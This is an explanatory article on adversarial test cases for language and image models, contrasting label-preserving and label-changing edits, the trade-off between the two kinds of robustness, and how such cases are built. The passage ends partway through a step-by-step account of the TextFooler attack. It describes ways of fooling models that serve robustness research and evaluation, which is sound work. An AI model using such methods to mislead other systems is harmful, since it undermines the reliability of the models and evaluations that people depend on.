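# Label-preserving and label-changing adversarial examples: what each kind of test shows about language models

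## What an adversarial test case is, and how such cases are classified

Researchers learn what a language model can do mostly by giving it a test, which is a list of items. In reading comprehension, where much of the work on altered tests began, an item is a short passage with a question about it. Each item has a gold answer (or gold label), the answer that the test's makers count as correct, and the model's score is the share of items it answers correctly. An adversarial test case is an item that someone has edited so that a model may get it wrong but a careful person would not.

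A very small item is enough to show how such edits work:

> Passage: The bridge opened in 1932. The tunnel opened in 1940.
> Question: When did the bridge open?

Suppose the gold answer to a question about a passage is 1932. A small edit to the passage is label-preserving if the gold answer stays the same. Misspelling "bridge" as "brigde" is an example, and a model ought to answer as it did before. Changing "1932" to "1937" is an equally small edit, but it is label-changing because a careful reader would now answer 1937, and the model's answer ought to change too.

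### Shortcuts, and why researchers edit test items

Researchers edit test items because a model can get an item right for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a reason a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Its simplest example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned only where the shapes were. The same problem can arise with ordinary photographs. Most photographs of cows include grass, so an image classifier can do well by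 detecting grass, but it will then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

Text allows similar shortcuts. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, define a shortcut as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model score highly without all the knowledge that the test's designers had in mind. In the bridge item, at least three rules lead to 1932. A model may find the year that belongs to the bridge, take the first year in the passage, or, if the bridge is famous, recall the date from its training text without using the passage. The item does not show which rule a model used, and adding more items of the same design would not help. Editing the item can separate the rules. If the sentence about the tunnel is moved to the start, taking the first year gives 1940. If 1932 is changed to 1937, a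 model that relies on memory still answers 1932.

Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the correct answer must stay the same. According to Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, the broadest accepted definition covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model give a wrong output. It does not require an original item, so it does not require an answer to be preserved. Ho and colleagues narrow the term to inputs that mislead models but not humans. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, start from an original that the model handles correctly and perturb it until the model fails. In their notation, the altered text has the same true label as the original, which excludes the changed digit.

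The broad definition suits a classification of tests better because it covers both classes. But it needs the condition that an edited item is valid only if a human would judge its stated gold answer to be correct, a condition Jia and Liang (2017) set for reading comprehension in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Otherwise, an apparent model failure may be the test-maker's mistake. How often edited items meet this condition depends a good deal on who or what made them.

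### The classification of Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues list fifteen methods of making adversarial items and divide them first by whether they keep the gold answer (eleven methods) or change it (four). For each method, they also record the level of the edit (what it adds or alters), who or what makes the edit, the dataset the original items came from, and whether the result is natural, meaning that such text could occur in the real world. Four of the fifteen rows show how the scheme works.

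| Method | Gold answer | Edit level | Creation method | Original dataset | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | kept | sentence | semi-automatic | SQuAD | no |
| SEARs | kept | question | automatic | SQuAD | yes |
| Contrast sets | changed | word | experts | DROP, Quoref and others | no |
| SAM | changed | word | automatic | SQuAD, HotpotQA, DROP, NewsQA | no |

AddSent is Jia and Liang's method of adding a distracting sentence to passages from SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. SEARs are rules that alter a few characters of a question without changing its meaning. A contrast set is a group of small, mostly label-changing edits that experts make to one item by hand. SAMs, or "semantics altering modifications", change what a passage reports, for example by putting the word "almost" in front of a verb. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) used them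 in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*.

Much of the scheme is empty. None of the four label-changing methods is listed at the level of characters, sentences or paragraphs. Only one of the fifteen methods adds a whole paragraph, and only contrast sets are made entirely by people. Ho and colleagues list sets of unanswerable questions separately, but "cannot be answered" is itself a gold answer, so an edit that changes the gold answer from 1932 to "cannot be answered" is label-changing. Adding the four such studies they name would bring the label-changing total to at most eight, compared with eleven label-preserving methods.

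The level column mixes the size of an edit with its location, so an edit to the "question" may change one character or reword the whole sentence. Naturalness is also related to location, since all six methods that Ho and colleagues mark as natural edit only the question or the answer options, while most of the methods they mark as unnatural alter the passage. The four datasets in the SAM row are almost certainly not the source of its items, because Schlegel and colleagues generated their passages, which are reports of invented football matches, from templates. The four are presumably the datasets the tested models were trained on.

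According to its limitations section, the survey mainly covers models that came before today's large language models, but newer work still favors label-preserving edits. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses seven families of edits, of which six keep the gold answer and one makes the question unanswerable. *perturber* (2026), a software catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families, describes all of them as semantics-preserving. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, applying five groups of label-preserving edits and four groups of label-changing ones to criminal cases. Changing a defendant's gender or wealth should not affect the outcome, but changing whether the defendant acted intentionally or negligently should.

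Part of the explanation is cost, because a label-changing edit needs a new gold answer, whereas a label-preserving edit keeps the original one. Schlegel and colleagues point out that experts are expensive, and that a program that alters existing passages cannot track how its changes affect the meaning, so someone has to check the results by hand anyway. They therefore wrote their football reports from scratch.

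Other surveys classify attacks differently. Roth and colleagues sort the components of an attack: its goal, the changes it may make, its method of searching for a change that works, and the constraints on the result. They argue that many attacks differ in only one component, so categories for whole attacks exaggerate the differences. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, sort attacks on fact-checking systems by the part of the system attacked and by the size of the edit, from a character to an article. They decided against using semantic preservation as a main axis because studies report it too unevenly. That is a fair reason in a survey, but the uneven reporting also makes scores hard to interpret, since we can't tell whether a changed answer is a failure or a success without knowing whether the gold answer is still correct after the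 edit.

### The bridge item at every level

The empty cells in the survey can be filled, because the bridge item allows an edit of either class at every level.

| Edit level | Gold answer stays 1932 | Gold answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "brigde" for "bridge" | "1937" for "1932" in the passage (new answer: 1937) |
| Word | "during 1932" for "in 1932" | "tunnel" for "bridge" in the question (new answer: 1940) |
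| Sentence | Add "The ferry terminal opened in 1951." | Add "The first of these dates is a misprint for 1923." (new answer: 1923) |
| Paragraph | Add a paragraph on the history of the harbour, full of dates, with no mention of the bridge | Add a paragraph in which the town archive withdraws 1932 as an error and gives 1934 (new answer: 1934) |

How a case is created is independent of which of these cells it belongs to. A few lines of code can transpose two letters, or replace a digit and record the new gold answer at the same time. The ferry sentence could be produced semi-automatically, with a program filling in the pattern "The X opened in Y" and a person checking that X is not another name for the bridge. The archive's correction is easiest to write by hand. Naturalness is also independent of the cells. People type "brigde" and newspapers print corrections, but the ferry sentence reads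 a little oddly at the end of a passage about something else.

The size of an edit therefore does not determine its class. Changing one digit changes the answer, while adding two hundred words about the harbour does not. The study of adversarial examples developed around images, where size is a somewhat better guide. Noise too faint to see cannot change what a picture shows, whereas, as Jia and Liang observe, changing one word can drastically change the meaning of a paragraph. Even for images, size is not a reliable guide, since Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The SAM edits insert between one and four words. In one of the football reports, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scores from 23, so Daniel has the farthest goal. If the word "almost" is inserted so that Daniel almost curls it in, the answer becomes Collins.

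The class of an edit also depends on the question. Changing 1940 to 1941 in the passage is label-preserving for the question about the bridge but label-changing for the question "When did the tunnel open?" Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, met this difficulty when they replaced words with their antonyms to change the gold answers of a test. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does when "bad" replaces "great", because the support comes from "we should go out and have fun". So they picked tasks in which an antonym was likely to change the answer, and left out the items whose answer it probably would not change.

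### Keeping the meaning and keeping the answer

The change from 1940 to 1941 also shows the difference between preserving a passage's meaning and preserving the gold answer, which the literature often blurs. The edit changes the meaning, because the passage now makes a different claim, but the gold answer to the bridge question stays the same. A meaning-preserving edit, such as the misspelling or swapping the order of the two sentences, leaves what the text says unchanged. A distractor is added text that looks relevant but does not affect the gold answer. It always changes the meaning because it adds a claim to the passage, as the ferry sentence does.

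Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that attacks are typically assumed to keep both the meaning and the label, and that keeping the meaning mostly guarantees keeping the label. That seems right, except for questions about the wording itself, such as "How many words are in the passage?", where a paraphrase can change the answer. But an edit can keep the label without keeping the meaning, and the term "semantics-preserving" now often covers such edits. *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for measuring how strongly models react to changes in a prompt, counts an edit as semantics-preserving if it leaves the expected gold answer unchanged and removes no information that the question needs. The ferry sentence meets both conditions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* likewise classifies padding with non-essential text as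 meaning-preserving.

Roth and colleagues distinguish the two conditions. In their running example, an attack changes "100°F" to "102°F" in the input to a translation system, which then wrongly outputs "22°C". They note that a rule requiring edits to preserve meaning would forbid this one.

The distinction matters for explaining errors. Suppose a model answers 1951 once the ferry sentence is added. Judged by the gold answer, the model is oversensitive, because its answer changed when the gold answer did not. Yet Jia and Liang diagnose such errors as overstability, a failure to respond to a difference in the text that matters to the answer. In their example, a model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same. The model that answers 1951 has likewise treated "ferry terminal" as if it meant "bridge".

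Both diagnoses are correct because they rest on different comparisons. Oversensitivity is diagnosed by comparing the edited passage with the original, and overstability by comparing the ferry sentence with one that would answer the question. A misspelling allows only the first comparison. So oversensitivity and overstability do not correspond exactly to the two classes of edit, and a label-preserving test made of distractors measures something different from one made of typos, even though the scores look alike.

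### What a model can do with an edited item

Suppose again that a model answers the original bridge item correctly. After an edit five things can happen.

| Edit | Model's answer | Outcome | What it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving: ferry sentence added | 1932 | keeps the right answer | The model sets aside what does not matter |
| Label-preserving: ferry sentence added | 1951, or anything else | loses the right answer | The model relies on wording, position or resemblance |
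| Label-changing: 1932 becomes 1937 | 1937 | gives the new answer | The model follows the text |
| Label-changing: 1932 becomes 1937 | 1932 | old-answer error | The model missed the edit or answered from memory |
| Label-changing: 1932 becomes 1937 | 1940, or anything else | gives another wrong answer | The edit had an effect, but the model did not work out the right consequence |

Correct answers on these tests can mislead as easily as wrong ones. A model that memorized the date 1932 from its training text and ignores the passage will still answer correctly after any label-preserving edit to that passage. A model that always picks the first year will correctly answer 1937 when the digit changes. Asking about the tunnel instead exposes the first-year rule, which still yields 1932, but it may not expose memorization, since the model may have memorized the tunnel's date too. Schlegel and colleagues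 make the general point that a low score on such tests is evidence that a model answers without comprehension, but a high score does not establish that it comprehends.

A model might miss Amanda Collins after the "almost" edit because it cannot compare distances in football reports at all. Schlegel and colleagues therefore give each item a control version, from which they delete the edited sentence. In this item's control, the gold answer is also Collins. They score a model on the edited version only if it answers both the original and the control correctly, so they can attribute an error to "almost" with some confidence.

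The old-answer error is the most studied of the three possible outcomes of a label-changing edit. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaced the answer in the passage with a substitute and counted how often a model still gave the original answer. The resulting "memorization ratio", in the notation of *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), is p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the number of original answers and p_s the number of substitute answers. If a model gives the original answer on 30 items out of 100, the substitute on 50 and something else on 20, the ratio is 30/80, or 0.375. The ratio excludes the last 20 items, so it can be low for a model that the edit merely confuses.

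*LastingBench* (2025) instead edits the question so that it contradicts the original, and leaves the passage unchanged. It took questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, still gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory questions, although it was allowed to reply "I don't know". *LastingBench* attributes this to memorized answers. The model could also have overlooked the change to the question, or the original answer could still have been correct for some of the edited questions.

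Keeping the original answer can also be reasonable. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* included some substitutes of the wrong type, as if a passage had read "The bridge opened in Geneva". When such a word replaced a number, a generative model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. A person who knew when the bridge opened might well do the same, and the paper suggests that this tendency may give partial protection against misinformation.

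Some scores do not distinguish between the possible outcomes of a label-changing edit. In the legal study, Chen and colleagues require that a model update its decision to the new correct one, but their "change alignment" score counts every item on which the decision differs from the earlier one. A model that changes its answer from 1932 to 1940 would succeed on this score even when the edited passage gives 1937. Invariance, their matching score for label-preserving edits, has a similar gap, because a model that is wrong in the same way before and after the edit counts as invariant. They also report whether the cited statutes are correct, which helps.

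The practice of counting any change in output as a pass goes back at least to *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018). When "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", the test requires only that the reply be different. This is defensible in open conversation, because no single reply is the right one. When a gold answer exists, the same criterion fails to distinguish a model that interpreted the edit correctly from one that the edit merely disrupted.

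### Other names for the same things

Niu and Bansal divide their edits into Should-Change, which corresponds to label-changing, and Should-Not-Change, which is a little narrower than label-preserving because it covers only edits that keep the meaning.

Two other pairs of names describe both an edit and the model's failure on it. Tramèr and colleagues use the terms sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples. Chen, Ji and Evans, who found the existing names confusing, prefer fickle and obstinate. A sensitivity-based or fickle example is a label-preserving edit that makes the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. An invariance-based or obstinate example is a label-changing edit on which the model makes the old-answer error. One obstinate example starts from two questions that ask for the difference between analog and digital systems. A model correctly labels them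 as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. When "sameness" replaces "difference" in one question, the model still labels them as duplicates, and its confidence rises to 97.6%.

Neither pair of names covers the case where a label-changing edit leads the model to switch to another wrong answer, because both definitions require the model's output to stay the same. This can happen when the answer is a year, but not when a test allows only two answers, such as duplicate or not.

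## Theory: why resisting one kind of edit can weaken a model against the other

Work on image classifiers suggests that teaching a model to ignore misspellings could make it worse at noticing a changed date. The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, in which developers search for small edits that make the model fail, add the edited items to the training data with their original labels, and train the model again. This method assumes that a small edit never changes the correct label, so when an edit does change it, the model is trained to give a wrong answer.

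### Two definitions

Tramèr and colleagues define both kinds of failure for a classifier f, which assigns a label to every input x. A labelling oracle O gives the true label. In practice O stands for what people would agree on, and it returns a special mark, ⊥, for an input that people could not label at all. The distance ‖x* − x‖ is the size of the edit that turns x into x*, and ε (epsilon) is an upper limit on that size. Suppose that f labels x correctly, so f(x) = O(x). Then:

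- x* is a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.
- x* is an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The first definition covers a small edit that changes the model's answer, and the second covers a small edit that changes the correct answer while the model keeps its old one. The first definition doesn't use the oracle's label for x*. Researchers who use it assume that every edit within ε preserves the true label, so they don't have to ask people to label each edited item.

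Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, without limiting the size of the edit. They constructed pictures of quite different things to which an image classifier gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. They partly blamed the standard training loss, which doesn't push a network to use all the evidence for a label once some of it is enough. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because they look only at the model's final answer. Without one, replacing a picture of an 8 with an unrelated digit that the model misclassifies as an 8 would count as an attack.

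Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same wrong answer can fall under either definition, because both definitions compare x* with the original it was made from. A 5 that the model classifies as a 3 is an invariance example if it was made from a 3, and a sensitivity example if it was made from another 5 that the model classified correctly.

### Why no choice of ε avoids both failures

A model is robust at x within a radius ε if it labels x correctly and gives the same label to every input within distance ε of x. Whether a good radius exists depends on how distance is measured. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every x, all inputs with the same true label as x are nearer to it than any input with a different one. In symbols, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), where the oracle O gives each input's true label. A distance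 that breaks this rule anywhere is misaligned.

The bridge item shows how easily a distance can be misaligned. Let the distance be the number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace. Changing "1932" to "1937" in the passage has size 1 and changes the gold answer. Adding the sentence "The ferry terminal opened in 1951." has size 35, counting the space before it, and leaves the gold answer at 1932.

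No radius works for both edits. Let ε* be the size of the smallest edit that changes the gold answer, which here is 1. Robustness within a radius below ε* never requires the model to ignore an edit that matters, but in this item such a radius permits no edits at all, so the model may still answer 1951 when the ferry sentence is added. A radius of 35 covers the ferry sentence, but it also covers the passage with 1937 in it, where a model that is robust within that radius must wrongly answer 1932. Any radius from 1 to 34 requires the same wrong answer and doesn't cover the ferry sentence.

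A large radius guarantees the old-answer error, but a small radius only makes oversensitivity possible, because the model might still get the ferry sentence right.

Images have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph. The two changes had the same measured size, but people can easily see the pineapple and can hardly see the noise.

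### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, so looking for a better distance is not an easier way around the problem.

If we had an aligned distance, we could use it to build a perfect nearest-neighbour classifier. We would take one correctly labelled example of each class and give each new input the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the nearest example always shares the input's true label. Conversely, we could turn a perfect classifier into an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it does not.

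For the bridge item, an aligned distance would have to place two hundred added words about the harbour nearer to the original than one altered digit, and do the reverse for a question about the harbour. Programming such a distance for every passage and question would require solving reading comprehension. The lemma does not rule out a distance that is only occasionally wrong. It also gives no estimate of how much harm an imperfect distance does, so experiments are needed to measure that.

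### The experiments with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiment in 2020 on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large edits. For each of 100 test pictures, a program found a similar-looking training picture of a different digit and made the original look more like it, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 pictures by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The program's edits succeeded on 37% of pictures and the hand edits on 88%.

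One of the models they tested came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move the model from the correct label. The model agreed with people on 60% of the automatically edited pictures (the results section of the paper gives 63%) and 12% of the manually edited ones. The proof was sound, and the model kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automatically edited pictures, in line with it. But people no longer gave the original label to 37 of those pictures, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored about the same.

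On the automatic edits that had changed people's labels at this radius, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with between 8% and 27% for five robust models. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models against increasingly large edits, agreement with people fell. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported this effect of robust training in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

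The theory does not fully explain why even models trained within a radius below 0.1 were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than the undefended network, since a radius that small should contain few such edits. A model trained at a radius of 0.2 gains little protection against label-preserving edits of size 0.3, but becomes more likely to keep its original prediction after label-changing edits of that size. So choosing a small radius does not fully solve the problem, at least on this dataset.

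Models with this defect still score 99% on unedited digits, which Tramèr and colleagues explain by a kind of shortcut. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to the picture hardly affect it, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Their toy version has two features. The first, x₁, is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the label in nearly all of the cleaned-up data. A change slightly larger than 1/2 can flip x₁ and with it the true label, but flipping x₂ takes a change of at least 1. A classifier that uses only x₂ is therefore accurate on test data and robust to any change up to 0.99, but its prediction stays the same when an edit to x₁ changes the true label.

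Also rotating and shifting the digits during training gave the robust models more examples of harmless changes. These models then agreed with people more often, but those trained against large edits still did worse than the undefended network.

### The same test in text

In 2022, Chen, Ji and Evans extended the question to language using BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are small by current standards. They tested the models on the two tasks from the earlier examples: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset) and spotting duplicate questions (QQP).

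Their label-preserving attack replaced any number of words with synonyms and succeeded if the model's answer changed. Their label-changing attack replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. If distance is the number of words changed, this is another case of misalignment, since ten synonyms are a larger edit than one antonym. For robust training they used SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training without changing the labels.

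On MNLI, fifteen rounds of this training lowered the synonym attack's success rate against BERT from 36% to 11%, while the antonym attack's success rate rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 67%. Accuracy on unedited items barely changed for BERT and fell by about 1.5 percentage points for RoBERTa, so an ordinary test score would have shown little of this change.

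The table gives attack success rates in percent from Chen, Ji and Evans's final comparison, with the synonym attack first and the antonym attack second. Lower is better for both. A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training, and the last column shows their proposed remedy. BERT's starting rates differ slightly from those above.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | SAFER | A2T | Balanced training |
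|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 37 / 57 | 11 / 63 | 22 / 57 | 26 / 34 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 31 / 56 | 10 / 67 | 20 / 57 | 28 / 33 |
| BERT, QQP | 21 / 45 | 5 / 50 | 15 / 36 | 16 / 16 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 19 / 41 | 5 / 46 | 13 / 42 | 17 / 13 |

The trade-off appears in every row for SAFER but is mostly absent for A2T, which made the models more resistant to synonyms with little or no loss of resistance to antonyms. For BERT on QQP, A2T lowered both rates. The trade-off also depends on the label-changing edit. When Chen, Ji and Evans added or removed a "not" instead of using antonyms, they found the trade-off again on QQP but no significant effect on MNLI.

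There is a further difficulty with the antonym figures. As the weather example showed, an antonym does not always change the gold answer. Chen, Ji and Evans judge that antonyms change the meaning most of the time, but they give no count. If an antonym leaves the gold answer alone and the model rightly keeps its answer, the attack still counts as a success. A model that has learned to ignore harmless changes will do this more often, so some of the rise from 56% to 63% could be good behaviour. Without human labels for the edited pairs, nobody can say how much. (Synonym swaps have the opposite defect, since some of them do change the meaning, and SAFER then trains the model on a wrong label.)

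Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, works on the distance itself. A model turns each text into a list of numbers before it answers, and d is the distance between two such lists. In the better of their two versions, the training adds a penalty of

max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)),

where x_syn is the original with synonyms swapped in, x_ant is the original with an antonym, and m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. The model thus learns a distance that comes closer to alignment, at least for these two kinds of edit.

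Compared with ordinary training, this method lowered the success rates of both antonym and synonym attacks for both models on both tasks. For BERT on MNLI, the rate fell from 57% to 34% for antonym attacks and from 37% to 26% for synonym attacks, while accuracy on unedited items held steady. Resistance to synonym attacks was still well below what SAFER achieved, so some of the tradeoff remains. The training also used the same kind of antonyms as the attack, so the gain may not carry over to other label-changing edits, such as changing a date or inserting "almost".

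### What the argument does not prove

The trade-off between the two kinds of robustness comes from a bad distance measure, so it need not affect every model. A classifier that always agrees with the oracle suffers neither failure, and a person who reads the bridge passage carefully will disregard the ferry and notice the 1937. The argument also applies only to models that treat everything within a fixed radius alike. If developers instead trained a model on a list of edits that people had checked one by one, the list would contain no label-changing edits, and the training would not force the model into an old-answer error.

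In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the dimension of the set of pictures that each of 18 image networks confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". In a network with no robustness, that set had about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of one class have around 20. The more robust networks had smaller sets, so they confidently accepted a narrower range of pictures. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness always brings more excessive invariance. But the study used edits of at most 8/255, or about 0.03 per pixel, far below the 0.4 of the MNIST experiment, and it did not test label-changing edits near a given picture. Its most robust networks were still very far from human perception.

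### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that repeat the design of Chen, Ji and Evans on a large language model, training it to resist label-preserving edits and then testing it on both kinds of edit. A few studies use similar designs.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. At first they trained it only to give the same probabilities for two phrasings of a question. It learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they added a training term that rewarded correct answers, the rate at which rephrasing flipped the model's answer dropped from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 yes-or-no questions. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

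This is the most extreme form of excessive invariance, but its cause differs from the one in the theory. The paraphrases were meant to keep the gold answer, so a badly chosen radius was not to blame. The training rewarded only consistency, and a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend combining any consistency objective with one based on correct answers. They also set out two requirements. If an edit g should not change the answer, the model should satisfy f(g(x)) = f(x). If g should change the answer, the model should satisfy f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the answer. For example, if g changes 1932 to 1937 in the passage, g′ makes the same change to the answer.

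*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) looked for a milder version of the problem in a robot-control model. Rewording the instruction cut the model's success rate by 38 points. Further training on reworded instructions eliminated this loss, while a comparison model given the same further training without rewordings still lost 32 points. The improved model might have achieved this by paying less attention to instructions altogether. A check did find a drop in attention to instructions, but the comparison model showed a similar drop, so the paper attributes it to the extra training and not to the paraphrases. This is modest evidence against a general trade-off.

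Other work measures both behaviours in finished models without varying the training. All four language models in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* did badly when an edit made the question impossible to answer, including the stronger ones, which handled surface edits well. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave programming problems to six models of that year, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and varied whether the function they had to write had a descriptive name.

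With the descriptive name, the models tested on shortened problems typically still solved more than 85% of them after 90% of the description was removed. With a neutral name, the figure was 65%. When a changed word such as "min" for "max" altered the task, the models' code still passed the tests for the old task in 46% of cases with the descriptive name and 34% without it. The descriptive name thus helped the models when text was missing, but made them more likely to write code for the old task when the task had changed. This resembles the trade-off, though it comes from the prompt and not from training. The 34% figure is only weak evidence that the models read the task better without the descriptive name, because code that fails the old tests may not solve the new task either.

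### Averaging over edits instead of taking the worst

The definitions of Tramèr and colleagues concern the worst case, in which a single bad edit within the radius is enough for failure. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define sensitivity as an average:

S(x; ε) = E[ D( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ) ], with x′ drawn from Π.

Here p(·|x) is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, D measures how much two such sets differ, and Π is a distribution over edited versions of x within ε. Suppose D runs from 0 to 1 and Π consists of 100 equally likely misspellings, of which 99 have no effect and one completely reverses the model's answer. The average difference is 0.01 and the worst case is 1. The average is arguably more informative for everyday typing errors, but it is close to useless against an attacker who can search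 for the one bad misspelling. It also cannot replace the worst case in an upper bound on risk, because it is never larger and usually smaller. Hiremath and Hiremath nevertheless make this substitution in one of their theorems.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, take a position between the two. They derive a limit on how far random changes shift a model's output, and the limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Rare edits may exceed it, but the user knows how rare they are.

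The average avoids the dilemma about the radius, because Hiremath and Hiremath can restrict Π to edits that preserve the meaning. The change from 1932 to 1937 then has no weight, however small it is. But instead of choosing a distance, someone must now decide which edits preserve the meaning, and the oracle was supposed to supply that judgement.

A low average sensitivity also doesn't show how a model handles label-changing edits, since a model that answers "Yes" to everything has a sensitivity of exactly 0. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an average for each kind of edit, using models that score how well a caption fits a picture. The first is the average change in score when the caption is paraphrased. The second is the share of cases in which the true caption scores higher than one with a wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every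 caption the same score would get 0 on both, which is the best possible result on the first measure and the worst on the second.

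## How test cases are made, and how often their gold answers hold

The theory assumes an oracle that gives the true answer to any edited item. Real tests have no oracle, so the gold answer after each edit has to come from an expert, a crowd worker, the writer of a rule, or a second model. Researchers who reviewed finished test cases found wrong gold answers in 1% to about half of them, depending on the task and how the cases were made.

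### Three ways to make a test case

An expert who writes edits by hand reads an item such as the bridge passage, picks a change, and works out the gold answer that follows from it. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, compare the main ways of making adversarial text. They judge hand-written cases the most likely to be grammatical and correctly labelled, but also expensive and hard to produce in large numbers. (Language models can now draft contrast sets, which leaves the expert to check them, and some researchers collect edits that people have really made.)

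Semi-automatic methods such as AddSent produce distractors like the ferry sentence. The program replaces "bridge" in the question with "ferry terminal", picks a false answer of the right kind, such as 1951, and combines the altered question and false answer into a statement. A person then rejects or repairs ungrammatical sentences. Thorne and Vlachos think an accidental label change is unlikely here, because the new sentence is about something else.

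People can also write rules in advance for making test cases. Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules for altering claims in FEVER, a dataset of short claims that a system must label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information. Of these, 23 keep the label and 42 negate the claim. For example, "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is refuted, because D'Antoni only produced the film. One rule rewords the claim and leaves it refuted, while another inserts "not" and makes it supported. Both kinds of edit therefore take equally little work, and one rule can be applied to many claims.

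A faulty rule, however, can mislabel many test cases in the same way. One of the published rules turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born", and the negation rules swap the labels "supported" and "refuted". The new label is correct if the original claim is true, but if the original gives the wrong birthplace, the swap would label "X was never born" as supported.

Fully automatic methods search for an edit that makes a particular model fail. A well-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe in detail. For a film review that the model correctly classifies, it works like this:

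1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word w in turn and measure its importance as F(X) − F(X without w), where F is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. (The formula has an extra term for cases where the deletion alone changes the model's answer.) Skip common words such as "the".
2. **Find substitutes.** For the most important word, take up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. Keep those with the same part of speech.
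3. **Check similarity.** Put each substitute into the review and have a second model score how close the new text is to the original. Discard any that score below a threshold.
4. **Query the model.** Run the model under test on each remaining version.
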